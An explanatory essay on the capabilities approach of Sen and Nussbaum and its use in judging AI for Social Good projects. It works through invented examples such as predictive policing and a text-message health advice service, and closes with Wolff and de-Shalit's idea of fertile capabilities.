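# The capabilities approach in AI for Social Good: fertile capabilities and how they secure others

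## Capabilities, functionings and AI for Social Good

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people live, and how just their society is, by what each person is able to do and be. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, introduced the idea of capability in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University. Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, later built a theory of justice on it, and the United Nations Development Programme draws on it in the Human Development Reports, which compare countries by more than their income. More recently, some computer scientists and philosophers have proposed the approach as a standard for AI for Social Good, which covers AI research and projects whose makers present them as serving social aims such as health, education or conservation. The field has many projects but little agreement on what makes one good.

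### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading or holding a job. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings that the person could achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of a commuter who takes the bus but may also be able to walk or cycle. The unused options are also part of the commuter's capability set. The set is made up of combinations because people can often do either of two things but not both. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, mentions the many American women who have to give up paid work to care for children or elderly relatives. Such a woman could hold a job or look after her family, but her capability set does not include doing both.

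Sen's standard example compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. Both go without food, so their nutritional functioning is the same, but their capabilities differ because only the person who is fasting could eat. A survey that recorded only meals or body weight would not show this difference.

A real opportunity also requires more than a legal right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Someone who lives close to the polling station may also lack it if she risks violence by going there. A person who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

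The number of options in a capability set is a poor guide to its value. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but almost nothing to anyone's freedom, while ridding a region of malaria greatly improves what people there can do without adding an option. Comparing capability sets therefore requires some judgement of what different functionings are worth. Sen does not think that people must agree on exact weights. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. If w is the weight on literacy, one unit of literacy with two of health is worth w + 2, and two units of literacy with one of health are worth 2w + 1. The first combination is worth 1 − w more than the second, which is positive for all four people, so they all rank it higher despite their different weights.

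Sen and Nussbaum both hold that governments should promote capabilities and let people choose their functionings. Nussbaum argues that a policy that makes people live healthily may override how they want to live, whereas one that makes good health available to them does not. The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees about health and defends using state power to get people to adopt healthy habits. Nussbaum herself makes an exception for children, since compulsory schooling prepares them for adult capabilities. Focusing on capabilities is also difficult in practice, because observers can see what people do far more easily than what they could have done. Because many people in the Indian state of Gujarat take part in politics, Nussbaum infers that people there have the capability to do so, but she grants that someone might be fully able to vote and choose not to.

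### Why Sen rejected income and satisfaction as measures

Sen's case against income, and against resources in general, starts from two people who have the same amount, one of whom has a disability. She is worse off twice over, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. She can go only where her wheelchair can go, and she has to pay for the wheelchair before she can spend anything on her other goals. Her income shows neither fact. A bicycle makes the same point: it gives most people transport and gives none to a person without legs. (The literature calls the personal, social and environmental conditions behind such differences conversion factors.)

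People's satisfaction with what they have is also a flawed measure, because some people are easier to please than others. If the disabled woman takes great pleasure in very little and her able-bodied neighbour is hard to please, a policy of equalising satisfaction would send more money to the neighbour. Satisfaction can also reflect what Sen calls adaptive preferences. People living in deprivation tend to lower their expectations, and may then say, and believe, that they are content. In 1985 Sen wrote of beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives whose deprivations are "suppressed and muffled in the scale of utilities".

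Evidence from India is mixed on how often disadvantaged people fail to notice their own illnesses. If they did fail to notice them, people with no education should report less sickness than those with the most. *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) used three national surveys carried out between 1995 and 2004 and found that people with no education reported more sickness on all four measures. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared self-reported hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same individuals, and found that the self-reports substantially understated both conditions.

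These results are compatible because one concerns which groups report more illness and the other concerns how much illness goes unreported. Neither study observed lowered expectations directly, and people may not report hypertension because nobody has measured their blood pressure. Together, the studies suggest that self-reports are informative but can miss serious disease. This is consistent with Sen's claim that satisfaction should not be the only measure, but it does not justify ignoring what poor people say about their lives.

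Capabilities, resources and happiness may also be less separate than Sen makes them. Clark, in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, surveyed ordinary South Africans about what makes a good life. Clark sides with Sen overall but finds that capabilities overlap with the other two. Sen's approach can accommodate some of this overlap because it counts feeling happy as one functioning among others.

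Sen's remaining objection is to adding up welfare across people. A society that wanted the largest total would give each extra dollar to whoever could get the most welfare out of it. Disabled and sick people often get less from a dollar, because they have costs that others do not, so money would move away from them. This objection applies directly to AI projects, whose designers usually maximise some total or average.

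### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Nussbaum's aim is to set out a minimum of justice, the things a government must secure for every citizen. Sen's main aim is to compare how well people live, and for that he uses neither a threshold nor a fixed list (whether there should be a list at all is in dispute). Nussbaum names ten central capabilities:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
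2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with an adequate education and with freedom of expression and religion.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and forming attachments without overwhelming fear.
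6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and planning one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with and caring about others, and having the social conditions for self-respect.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and being able to own property and seek work on equal terms.

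Each of the ten capabilities has a threshold, the minimum level that every person is owed. A government cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability by supplying more of another or by paying people money. If it suppresses a citizen's religion, it treats her unjustly even if she is well fed. Nussbaum leaves the exact levels to each country's constitution and politics, and says they should be ambitious without being utopian. Some capabilities, such as voting, must be equal and not just above an ample minimum. Giving women half as many votes as men would be an insult however much those votes could achieve. Housing, by contrast, can be unequal as long as everyone's is decent. Nussbaum otherwise takes no general position on inequalities above the threshold.

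The threshold applies to each person. A programme that raises a household's income may not help the wife or the daughter, so Nussbaum criticises policies that treat the family as a single unit. Some of the ten capabilities support others, and the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call the supporting ones "fertile".

Nussbaum also distinguishes internal from combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are developed states of the person: skills, learning, confidence, bodily fitness. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the political, social and economic conditions in which the person can use it. "Capability" on its own normally means the combined kind. Many states educate people well enough to speak about politics but punish them for speaking, so these people have the internal capability but not the combined one. Gujarat, by contrast, has opened politics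 to everyone but has done much less to give poor people, women and religious minorities the education and confidence to take part. The distinction is useful for AI projects because many develop only internal capabilities. A tutoring program may teach someone to write software, but whether that person can then work as a programmer depends on employers.

### What counts as AI for Social Good

AI for Social Good covers a wide range of projects. In *How to Design AI for Social Good*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) mention models that predict septic shock in hospital patients, patrol planning against poachers, a system for spreading HIV education among homeless young people, and tools that help keep students enrolled. Their working definition covers the design, development and deployment of AI systems in ways that "prevent, mitigate or resolve problems adversely affecting human life" or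 the natural world, enable developments that are "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable, or do both.

A project has to meet only one half of Floridi and colleagues' definition, so the definition excludes very little. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Envisioning Communities* that it covers projects with widely different outcomes. It also doesn't specify for whom a development has to be preferable. Floridi and colleagues wrote it to find out what makes such projects succeed, not to sort good projects from bad. They drew seven design factors from a review of 27 cases and called a yes-or-no label of "for social good" needlessly reductive. They also accept that new harms can offset a project's benefits, and that AI is often the wrong tool for a social problem.

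The sharpest criticism concerns the word "good". In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) observes that data scientists have hardly debated what it means and rely on rough proxies, such as treating crime or poverty as bad. As a result, the same label covers work meant to make police officers more accountable and work that predicts and classifies crimes to help police investigations. "When the movement encompasses everything, it stands for nothing," Green writes. A University of Southern California research centre set up to use AI for social benefit produced a paper that classified gang crimes in Los Angeles using police data that Green describes as notoriously biased. Many residents of the neighbourhoods concerned would call that project a harm.

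Green wants disagreement about the definition to be out in the open, and does not ask everyone to accept a single one. Green makes an exception for Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research group that aims to improve access to opportunity for communities that have historically had little of it. This goal is close to the language of capabilities. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, has similarly complained in print that definitions of AI for Social Good tend to ignore how the projects affect disadvantaged groups.

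### Judging one project in two ways

Bondi and colleagues propose the capabilities approach as the missing standard, in a framework they call PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies). One of their examples is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen and the police send more officers there.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people adopts such a system (the figures here are invented). Robberies fall, and every resident gains 2 points of well-being, 20,000 in all. But the extra officers stop and search 1,500 residents much more often than before, and those residents lose 6 points each, 9,000 in all. Measured by total benefit, the town is better off by 11,000 points, although 1,500 people are each 4 points worse off. Bondi and colleagues compare this to a familiar fault in machine learning, where a model trained on unbalanced data does well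 on the majority class and badly on the minority.

A capability assessment starts with what each resident can now do. The other 8,500 residents can walk home after dark or keep a shop open late, which are gains in bodily integrity and in control over their environment. The 1,500 have the same protection from robbers but can no longer count on crossing town without being searched. This is a loss in the same two capabilities on Nussbaum's list, and in affiliation too if the searches humiliate them. If these losses put them below the threshold, the other residents' gains do not compensate, because no one's capabilities are a means to someone else's.

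The same software might instead widen the opportunities of people who had the fewest, if the patrols protected a district that had suffered most of the robberies and the officers there did not stop people without cause. Whether it does depends on how the police behave, which the accuracy of the forecasts does not measure.

Critics have objected that the approach focuses on individuals and neglects groups, institutions and power. Bondi and colleagues reply that what an individual can do depends largely on these. The policing case partly supports their reply, since a resident's freedom to cross town depends on how officers treat the resident's group. The assessment still does not establish how much liberty a given amount of safety is worth, and Bondi and colleagues leave that judgement to community members.

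Green argues that an algorithm should be compared with other possible reforms as well as with the current system, and gives bail in the United States as an example. A score that predicts which defendants will be rearrested before trial may look like progress compared with jailing people who cannot pay. But if the alternative is to abolish pretrial detention, as others propose, the score helps to keep the practice in place.

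## How an AI system changes what a person can do

A person can have a resource without being able to use it. A bicycle, for example, has the useful characteristic of carrying a person faster than she can walk. She can use this in several ways, such as riding to work or to college. If she rides it, she achieves a functioning, in this case getting about. How much of a functioning someone gets from a resource depends on her conversion factors.

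In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns (2017) sorts these factors into three groups. Personal conversion factors are traits of the individual, such as physical condition, reading skills and whether she has learned to ride a bicycle. Social factors come from the society she lives in and include public policies, norms about what women may do, discrimination, and power relations between classes, sexes, races or castes. Environmental factors come from climate, terrain and what people have built, such as roads and bridges. A woman with a bicycle, strong legs and a good road still cannot travel by bicycle if her neighbours will not let women ride.

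Many conversion factors can change. Someone who cannot walk has little mobility in a town with bad roads, no wheelchairs and buses she cannot board. With the same body, she has far more mobility in a town where she has a right to a wheelchair, buses can carry it, and strangers routinely help. Robeyns recommends looking at resources and conversion factors separately because this shows people who want to expand capabilities where they can intervene.

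### Sen's notation

Sen put the steps into notation in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985):

b = f(c(x))

Here x is the bundle of resources a person has, and c(x) lists the characteristics of those resources, or what they are good for. One way of using them is f, and b is the resulting set of functionings. A bicycle has the same characteristics whoever owns it, but the ways of using it vary from person to person because of conversion factors.

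Now let X stand for all the bundles of resources within a person's reach, and F for all the ways of using them that are open to her. Her capability set, Q, is

Q = {b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X}

In words, Q contains every combination of functionings that she could reach by choosing one available bundle and one available way of using it.

Suppose a woman can afford either a bicycle or a radio. With the bicycle she could either take a job in town or attend college there, and with the radio she could follow the news, so her capability set has three members. Her neighbour has the same money but never learned to ride, so her set has only one member, following the news. If bicycles became cheap enough for both women to buy one as well as a radio, the first could combine the news with the job or the college, but the neighbour would gain nothing until somebody taught her to ride.

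### Where an AI system can act

Bondi and colleagues similarly divide the ingredients of a capability into a person's own characteristics, the external resources she has access to, and her wider material and social environment. An AI system can change any of them.

A program that teaches an adult to read changes the person. She can then read road signs, contracts and newspapers unrelated to the program, and she keeps the skill if the program shuts down.

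A visual question answering system, which answers questions about a picture, is a resource. A blind user can photograph a tin or a street sign and ask what is written on it. The user has this ability only as long as the tool works. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) point out that once people rely on an AI system for something important, its faults become dangerous to them, even if the task looks harmless.

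Predictive policing affects what people can do by changing their environment. In the invented town described earlier, the software changed where police officers went, which widened some residents' opportunities and narrowed others', without giving residents any new skill or tool. Bondi and colleagues want evaluators to ask both whether capabilities grow and how the change is distributed. They would not call a project "for social good" if it raises well-being in some places but leaves members of the wider community less able to choose the lives they value.

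People can lose opportunities in this way without knowing that an AI system exists. London and Heidari mention software that screens job applications, which may reject an applicant who never learns it was used.

One system can also have several effects at once. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, observe that telemedicine gives a patient a new resource but can also alter her relationship with her doctor. They add that technology can change what people take a capability to be, an effect that does not fit the threefold division. Social media platforms, for example, have changed how people think about personal relationships. This makes the result harder to measure, because answers to a survey about friendship may mean different things before and after people start using the technology.

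### One advice service and three users

Suppose a clinic offers free health advice by text message. A user describes her symptoms, and a language model replies with advice on what to do at home and whether to see a nurse. Suppose also that three people use the service and the advice is equally accurate for all of them.

| | Asha | Binta | Chipo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | Reads well | Reads well | Cannot read |
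| Phone | Her own | Her husband's; he reads the messages | Her own |
| Nearest clinic | 2 km | 2 km | 40 km, with no bus |
| What she can now do | Find out whether her child's fever needs a nurse, and see one that day | Ask about things she does not mind her husband knowing, when he lends her the phone | Ask a question when somebody will type and read for her |
| What she still cannot do | Get treatment that the clinic does not offer | Ask in private about contraception or an injury | Get to a nurse when the reply tells her to |

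Asha could already walk to the clinic, and now she can also tell when she needs to. She has this ability even in a year when nobody in her family falls ill. Binta lives just as close and reads just as well, but her husband's control of the phone limits what she can ask. If he finds a question about contraception, she may be worse off than before the service began. Chipo depends on someone else to read for her and has to tell that person about her health. When the reply is to see a nurse today, she cannot act on it.

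These obstacles call for different remedies. Spoken messages would let Chipo use the service alone and treat what she can at home, but the clinic would still be 40 km away. A nurse who visited her village every week would help her more. Binta needs her own phone, if her husband would let her keep it, and he might overhear spoken replies. A more accurate model would mostly help Asha, who already benefits most. The provider might not see any of these differences in its own data, which would show three women sending questions and receiving good answers.

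### When a new option is a real benefit

Almost any AI product adds some option to somebody's capability set, but the option may matter as little as a tenth brand of washing powder. London and Heidari, a philosopher and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, try to define the difference between a trivial benefit and one that matters. They rewrite Sen's equation as

b = f(x; s, c)

Here c stands for the person's own characteristics, such as strength or literacy, and no longer for those of the resource. The new term s stands for the conditions of her society, including its infrastructure and norms. When she chooses, she can pick x and f but has to take c and s as they are. Over the years she may change c and s by learning, campaigning or moving away.

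London and Heidari then add two standards. The first is a threshold for each fundamental capability, and they suggest using Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. They call the part of Q that meets every threshold the person's real freedom, written Q\*. The second standard is the person's own considered values. People care about several things that do not reduce to one score, so the model scores each possible life on each of them.

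Suppose a person cares about her career and her family, and three lives are open to her, which score (8, 3), (4, 7) and (4, 3) on career and family respectively. The third life is ruled out because each of the others is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The first is better for her career and the second for her family, so neither rules out the other, and both belong to what London and Heidari call her maximal life plans.

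An AI system is permissible, on their account, only if it meets two conditions. It must leave her at least one way of living that meets every threshold, so that Q\* is not empty. And for each of her maximal life plans, it must leave her an option that is at least as good by her own values. The first condition is weak by itself, because a system could take away all but one acceptable life and still satisfy it. But if her employer's scheduling software rules out (4, 7) and leaves her (8, 3), it breaches the second condition, however decent the remaining life is.

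A benefit is meaningful only if it improves a person's real freedom or maximal life plans. London and Heidari's example of a weak benefit is a smart speaker that lets the user play music without picking up a phone. By contrast, a system that helps an older woman in the early stages of cognitive decline to plan meals, shop within her budget and cook may let her keep living independently. A tool that builds web pages from plain instructions may matter a great deal to someone whose life plan centres on a small business, and hardly at all to someone else.

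London and Heidari's formal definitions of weak benefit and improved real freedom need repair. They require that every old option have a counterpart that is at least as good, and that some option in the new set beat some option in the old one. An unchanged set can pass this test. If a woman can walk or take the bus and prefers the bus, her options pass without changing, because the bus beats walking. London and Heidari's explanation in prose makes it clear that they intend a stricter test, in which the system must add an option or replace one with something better. An unchanged set cannot pass their definition for life plans, because no existing option beats a maximal one.

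The model is more useful for distinguishing the ways help can go wrong. Suppose a son installs a monitoring system in his mother's home because he cares about her safety, while she cares more about her privacy. If she is competent and understands the risk, this is unjustified paternalism. If he gets her to accept it by threatening to stop helping her, it is also coercion, and if he hides how much the system records, it is deception. Testing how accurately the system detects falls would not reveal any of these problems.

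London and Heidari do not estimate Q, the thresholds or anyone's values for a real system, and they warn against turning the model into an automated compliance check. The model covers competent adults one at a time, treats their values as fixed, and does not rank the claims of different people. It also describes a single moment, which is a serious gap for anyone studying whether one capability leads to others, since a new skill or a first job may take years to have such effects.

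### What designers assume about users

Ratti and Graves want to find out, before a system is in use, who will be unable to benefit from it. This concerns them more than defining benefit does. They ask which conversion factors users must have to benefit, and how the design accounts for them. The first question requires philosophical and social research, and the second requires a technical investigation of the system.

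Ratti and Graves's main case is a health-risk algorithm in the United States that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used spending on health care as a stand-in for medical need. Spending can reflect need among people who can get care, but someone without insurance or a nearby doctor may be very ill and spend little. In Ratti and Graves's terms, the developers assumed that everyone had the same conversion factors. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault without using the capabilities approach, but the approach gives developers a reason to look for this kind of fault in other systems at the design stage.

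Ratti and Graves illustrate such a search with an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose patients from their electronic health records. The company may assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, though some people in insecure housing lack them. It may exclude scanned documents in favor of records that export cleanly, because software makes mistakes in reading scans. If the scans come mostly from poorly served areas, the patients there drop out of the data. A missing test result is also ambiguous, because the patient may have had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice, or carefully checked her blood sugar at home.

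One proposal is an internal audit in four steps. Developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages that describe using data or assumptions about conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists examine those passages, then discuss possible changes with the developers.

Ratti and Graves's four-step procedure is closer to something a company could use than London and Heidari's model, but it remains a proposal. Ratti and Graves consider only the capability for health, though they acknowledge that capabilities are interrelated. They report no audit of a real product, so it is unknown whether the procedure would catch faults that an ordinary test for bias misses, or whether patients would be able to do more afterwards. Patients have no part in any of the four steps, though Chipo might point out the distance to the clinic sooner than an auditor would find it in the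 documentation.

### What the Human Development Reports measure

The *Human Development Report 2025*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), argues that development will depend less on what AI can do than on the choices people make about it. UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries for the report. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 14.4% of respondents in countries with low or medium human development had used AI for health, education or work in the past month, compared with 23.6% in countries with high human development and 19% in those with very high human development. About two thirds of respondents in the first two groups expected to use it in these ways within a year, compared with 45.9% in countries with very high human development.

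The usage figures are surely out of date by now. They suggest that use did not depend only on a country's level of development, and that people in less developed countries had higher hopes for AI. They do not show what anyone gained from using it. Asha, Binta and Chipo could all truthfully say that they had used AI for their health in the past month. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* was a public opinion survey designed to measure perceptions of AI's impact, and it did not test what people could do with AI that they could not do without it.

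To address this gap, the 2025 report calls for new benchmarks that assess what AI does for human development, alongside the existing ones for progress and safety, according to a summary of its chapters by the Islamic Economics Project (2025). These benchmarks would require following people as well as testing models, so they would be much slower and more expensive to run.

The successor, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December, is about people and nature. It introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories and a pilot index of planetary hazards, neither of which measures the effects of AI. It also reports that the global Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. This slowdown doesn't show whether AI helped or harmed human development, because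 the index averages achievements over whole populations and many other things affect it, including war and the climate.

### Power and institutions

The objection that the capabilities approach is too individualistic to deal with power can also be raised about the advice service. An evaluator who assesses people one at a time might record Binta's difficulty as a fact about her and overlook the rules of her household and village.

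The reply from Bondi and colleagues answers the charge that the capabilities approach cannot register the effects of power, since Binta's surroundings are part of every capability she has. Robeyns lists power relations among the social conversion factors, so a description of what Binta can do is incomplete unless it includes her husband's control of the phone. If husbands in her village normally control the phone, the same gap will appear for other women there. The approach holds that each individual's life is what finally matters, but this does not require explaining a person's situation by facts about her alone.

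London and Heidari's framework is less successful at explaining where power comes from. Their equation treats society as an input, s, which the person has to take as given, and leaves out who made s what it is and who profits from keeping it that way. Their account of domination goes somewhat further. It covers anyone with enough control over another person's information or circumstances to steer her choices, such as someone who decides what a social media platform shows its users. But it describes one party's power over another, which falls well short of an analysis of a labour market or a government.

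Some opportunities also depend on a group. A worker cannot strike alone, for example. An evaluator can record whether each worker is able to join a strike, but to explain why, he would have to study the union, the employer and the law. The capabilities approach does not supply this explanation, though it allows for one. In UNDP's 2025 report, the chapter on power and influence shifts the focus from the people who use AI to those who supply it and the kinds of AI they produce.

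The same division applies to the advice service. A person-by-person assessment would show that Chipo cannot reach a nurse and that better software will not change this. To learn why the nearest clinic is 40 km away and who could have one built closer, an assessor would have to examine the health ministry and its budget.

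## What makes a capability fertile

Capabilities can support each other. A healthy person finds it easier to work, and someone with work can usually afford better food and a doctor. Sen made this a central theme of *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he describes the expansion of people's freedoms as both the goal and the means of development. Later writers asked which capabilities do the most to secure others.

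### From instrumental freedoms to fertile functionings

Sen names five "instrumental freedoms", which are valuable in themselves and also help people to gain other freedoms:

- political freedoms, such as choosing and criticising a government
- economic facilities, such as being able to trade, work and borrow
- social opportunities, mainly education and health care
- transparency guarantees, the openness that lets people trust those they deal with
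- protective security, such as unemployment benefit, which keeps people out of destitution

Schooling, for example, prepares people for work, and their taxes then pay for schools and clinics. Sen's best-known example is his observation that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argued that a government facing elections and a free press has strong reasons to prevent one. Democracy has done less to reduce everyday malnutrition, which has remained widespread in India.

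Even if all five freedoms support one another, a government with a limited budget has to decide where to start. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) took up this problem in *Disadvantage*, which combines political philosophy with interviews in Britain and Israel with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. People who are badly off in one way are often badly off in several, and Wolff and de-Shalit wanted governments to find out which problems cause the others.

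Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit introduced the terms "fertile functioning" and "corrosive disadvantage". A fertile functioning is one "the securing of which is likely to secure further functionings". It may benefit other functionings directly or reduce the risk of losing them. A corrosive disadvantage is a deprivation that causes further deprivations.

A capability is not always fertile just because lacking it causes other disadvantages. Living in constant fear of assault damages many parts of a person's life, but someone who has always been safe may get few further advantages from her safety. Conversely, a sense of humour may help a person in many ways, even though lacking one does little harm. Wolff and de-Shalit also point out that removing the cause of a problem does not always solve it. If parental abuse drove someone to drugs, ending the abuse may not end the addiction.

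### Vasanti's two loans

In *What Makes Life Good?*, Nussbaum (2011) explains these ideas through the life of Vasanti, a woman in her early thirties whom she met in Ahmedabad, Gujarat. Vasanti's husband drank and gambled away the household's money. When it ran out, he had a vasectomy because the state government paid men to have one. This left Vasanti without children, and childless women are more likely to suffer domestic violence. Her husband became more abusive, and the police did nothing to help her.

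Domestic violence was a corrosive disadvantage in Vasanti's life. It violated her bodily integrity and put her health, emotional life, relationships and ability to plan at risk. Nussbaum adds that women in this position usually live with fear and suppressed anger, and often take no real pleasure in love. Leaving her husband did not undo all the harm, and Vasanti still could not read and had little money and no home of her own.

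Vasanti's brothers took her in. This was lucky, because many Indian families refuse to take back a married daughter, and many of the women they turn away end up on the street with no alternative to sex work. Vasanti lived in her brothers' shop and earned a small income on one of her late father's sewing machines, making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers then lent her the money for another machine, which rolls the edges of saris.

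By this stage she had a refuge, some work and an income, but she could not count on keeping them. Her brothers could have demanded the money back or put her out of the house at any time. She lacked capability security, an idea Nussbaum takes from Wolff and de-Shalit, who treat insecurity as a disadvantage even if the feared loss never happens. A casual worker who may lose her job tomorrow is worse off than a permanent employee on the same wage. In *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges, 2006), Wolff also claims that being at risk makes a person worse off even if she does not know about it, which he accepts is controversial.

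To judge whether a capability is secure, Nussbaum would ask how well it can withstand changes in the market and in politics. Feeling secure is not enough, she points out, because a government could trick people into believing they were safe. A constitution can help, but only if people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges.

Vasanti then joined the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an organisation in Ahmedabad that offers poor women loans, education, health care and a trade union. SEWA helped her get a bank loan and repay her brothers. She was still in debt, but she no longer had to keep her brothers happy. As long as she worked regularly, she could make the payments and save a little. The new loan was more secure than the old one, though illness or a fall in demand for her sewing could still have left her unable to pay.

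Nussbaum credits the loan with several further benefits. Vasanti did not have to return to her husband, and she had more choice of work. She befriended Kokila, another woman in the movement, although Vasanti was from the high Brahmin caste and Kokila from a lower one. Together they campaigned against domestic violence. Nussbaum describes them helping other battered women report their cases and pressing the police to act. Vasanti also gained self-respect and was planning to take SEWA's classes in reading and writing. She had repaid nearly all of the loan when Nussbaum met her several years after she received it.

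Nussbaum concludes from this that access to credit was a fertile capability for Vasanti. The case illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence about credit. Vasanti's family had already got her out of her marriage when SEWA helped her, and the loan helped her stay out. The loan also came with membership of a women's movement that rejected caste divisions. A bank offering the same terms might have given her the same security without the friendship or the politics. Nussbaum herself says that Vasanti and Kokila would have been very unlikely to become friends without SEWA.

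### How one capability secures another

One capability can help secure another by at least four routes. A functioning may be necessary for others, or it may supply useful skills or resources. A capability may also provide a way out of a bad situation or lower the risk of losing something else. These routes can overlap, but they fail for different reasons.

A necessary input is a functioning without which another is impossible. A severely undernourished child, for example, cannot play football. In *Functioning and Capability*, Crocker distinguishes being nourished from the later activities it makes possible, such as working or playing. Schoolwork can also depend on food. Wolff and de-Shalit report that when more Israeli families fell into poverty in the late 1990s and children went hungry, teachers said these children could not concentrate and their results got worse.

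But a child needs more than food to play on a football team. She also needs free time, somewhere to play and other children who will let her join in. Latkovskis (2021), in *Capabilities, Autonomy, and Education*, makes a similar point about cycling, which requires a bicycle, the skill to ride it and legal permission, none of which is enough by itself.

The same applies to literacy and work. Suppose that the only office jobs in a town require reading and that the employers hire only men. Write P(job | reads) for a woman's chance of getting an office job if she can read, and P(job | cannot read) for her chance if she cannot. Reading is a necessary input because

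P(job | cannot read) = 0

For reading to be fertile with respect to these jobs, it would have to raise her chance:

P(job | reads) > P(job | cannot read)

The first statement does not imply the second. While employers refuse to hire women, a woman has no chance of an office job whether or not she can read, so a course that teaches 100 women to read leads to no office jobs. If employers then start hiring one in five of the women who can read, women who never learned to read still get no office jobs, but the course leads to 20. This change comes from the employers' policy, since the women read no better than before.

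Excluding women from jobs and politics can also discourage literacy. Nussbaum describes Indian parents who send their sons to school but keep their daughters at home for housework, because they expect the daughters to have few openings in work and politics. The daughters then cannot read, which shuts them out of most jobs and confirms what the parents expected. In the 2001 census, 75.3% of Indian men were literate, compared with 53.7% of women. A 1992 constitutional amendment reserved a third of the seats on village councils for women, which gave parents a new reason to educate girls. Opening positions to women can therefore increase literacy as well as make it more useful.

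Some functionings supply skills or resources that help with many activities. A worker who can read can follow written instructions, check her payslip and look for a better job. Wolff and de-Shalit also discuss "soft skills", meaning knowing how to deal with institutions, for example to get a child into a good school or find a cheap loan in an emergency. Friends can be a resource too, because they pass on news of vacancies and look after each other's children. Some of these benefits reach the next generation. Wolff and de-Shalit note that parents with more schooling usually talk more with their children and use a richer vocabulary, which helps the children at school.

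Credit, land or a job can give a woman the means to leave a violent husband. Nussbaum argues that a woman who can leave does not have to put up with the beatings, and that a husband who knows she can leave is somewhat less likely to beat her. Being able to leave may thus protect a woman who never does. These resources protect her much less if her husband controls the money or the land, or if she does not see leaving as a real possibility. Vasanti stayed in her marriage for years, and Nussbaum says she did not yet have the firm views about her bodily integrity that she later held.

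A capability can also secure others by lowering risk. People often protect one functioning by endangering another. In the Chicago heat wave of 1995, which killed 739 people, many residents of high-crime areas were too afraid of assault to open their windows or go outside, and some died of the heat. Wolff and de-Shalit take this example from the sociologist Eric Klinenberg. Safer streets would have helped residents' health indirectly, by sparing them the choice between enduring the heat and risking assault.

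Lower risk also makes it easier to plan. Wolff told Berges about a man who has to borrow for an expensive wedding and would need years to repay the loan. If his job is insecure, borrowing would be imprudent, so he puts off getting married. A permanent job at the same wage would let him go ahead. Wolff calls this effect of insecurity "planning blight", and thinks that in extreme cases people become almost unable to make decisions.

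### Having friends or being able to make them

Nussbaum adopts Wolff and de-Shalit's terms but complains that they do not distinguish clearly between functionings and capabilities. She fears that in the phrase "fertile functioning", alliteration "has superseded theoretical clarity". Wolff and de-Shalit say that affiliation is fertile, but she cannot tell whether they mean that having relationships is fertile or that being able to form them is.

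In *On Fertile Functionings*, a published response to Nussbaum, De-Shalit and Wolff (2013) kept their term "fertile functioning". They describe it as an achievement in one area that is likely to bring benefits in others. One of their examples is having friends, meaning a supportive social network. On this definition, the benefits come from the friends a person actually has.

Wolff told Berges that he was wary of capabilities because they are difficult to measure and because he thought the idea was vague. Saying that someone can do something roughly means that she would do it if she met some condition, which could be as small as raising her hand or as large as changing her diet, job and social life. Wolff and de-Shalit therefore speak of a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". Wolff presents this as a friendly change to the capabilities approach rather than a refutation of it.

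Nussbaum's question about friendship matters in practice. If a heat wave comes next week, somebody will probably check on a woman who has four close friends. Perhaps nobody will think of a newcomer who has none, even if she could easily make some because she is sociable, has free evenings and lives among welcoming neighbours. She has the capability for friendship, but friendships take time to form, so help in an emergency depends on the functioning, which is already having friends.

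Nourishment works the same way. A person who is fasting could eat, but she won't have the strength for a marathon until she does. But when the capability is a way out of a bad situation, having it can be enough. A wife may be safer because she could leave, even if she stays. Similarly, a family's savings can protect it for years even if no one spends them. So neither Nussbaum's question nor de-Shalit and Wolff's definition needs a single answer for every case. Necessary inputs and help from friends usually depend on actual functionings, while ways out can work through capabilities alone.

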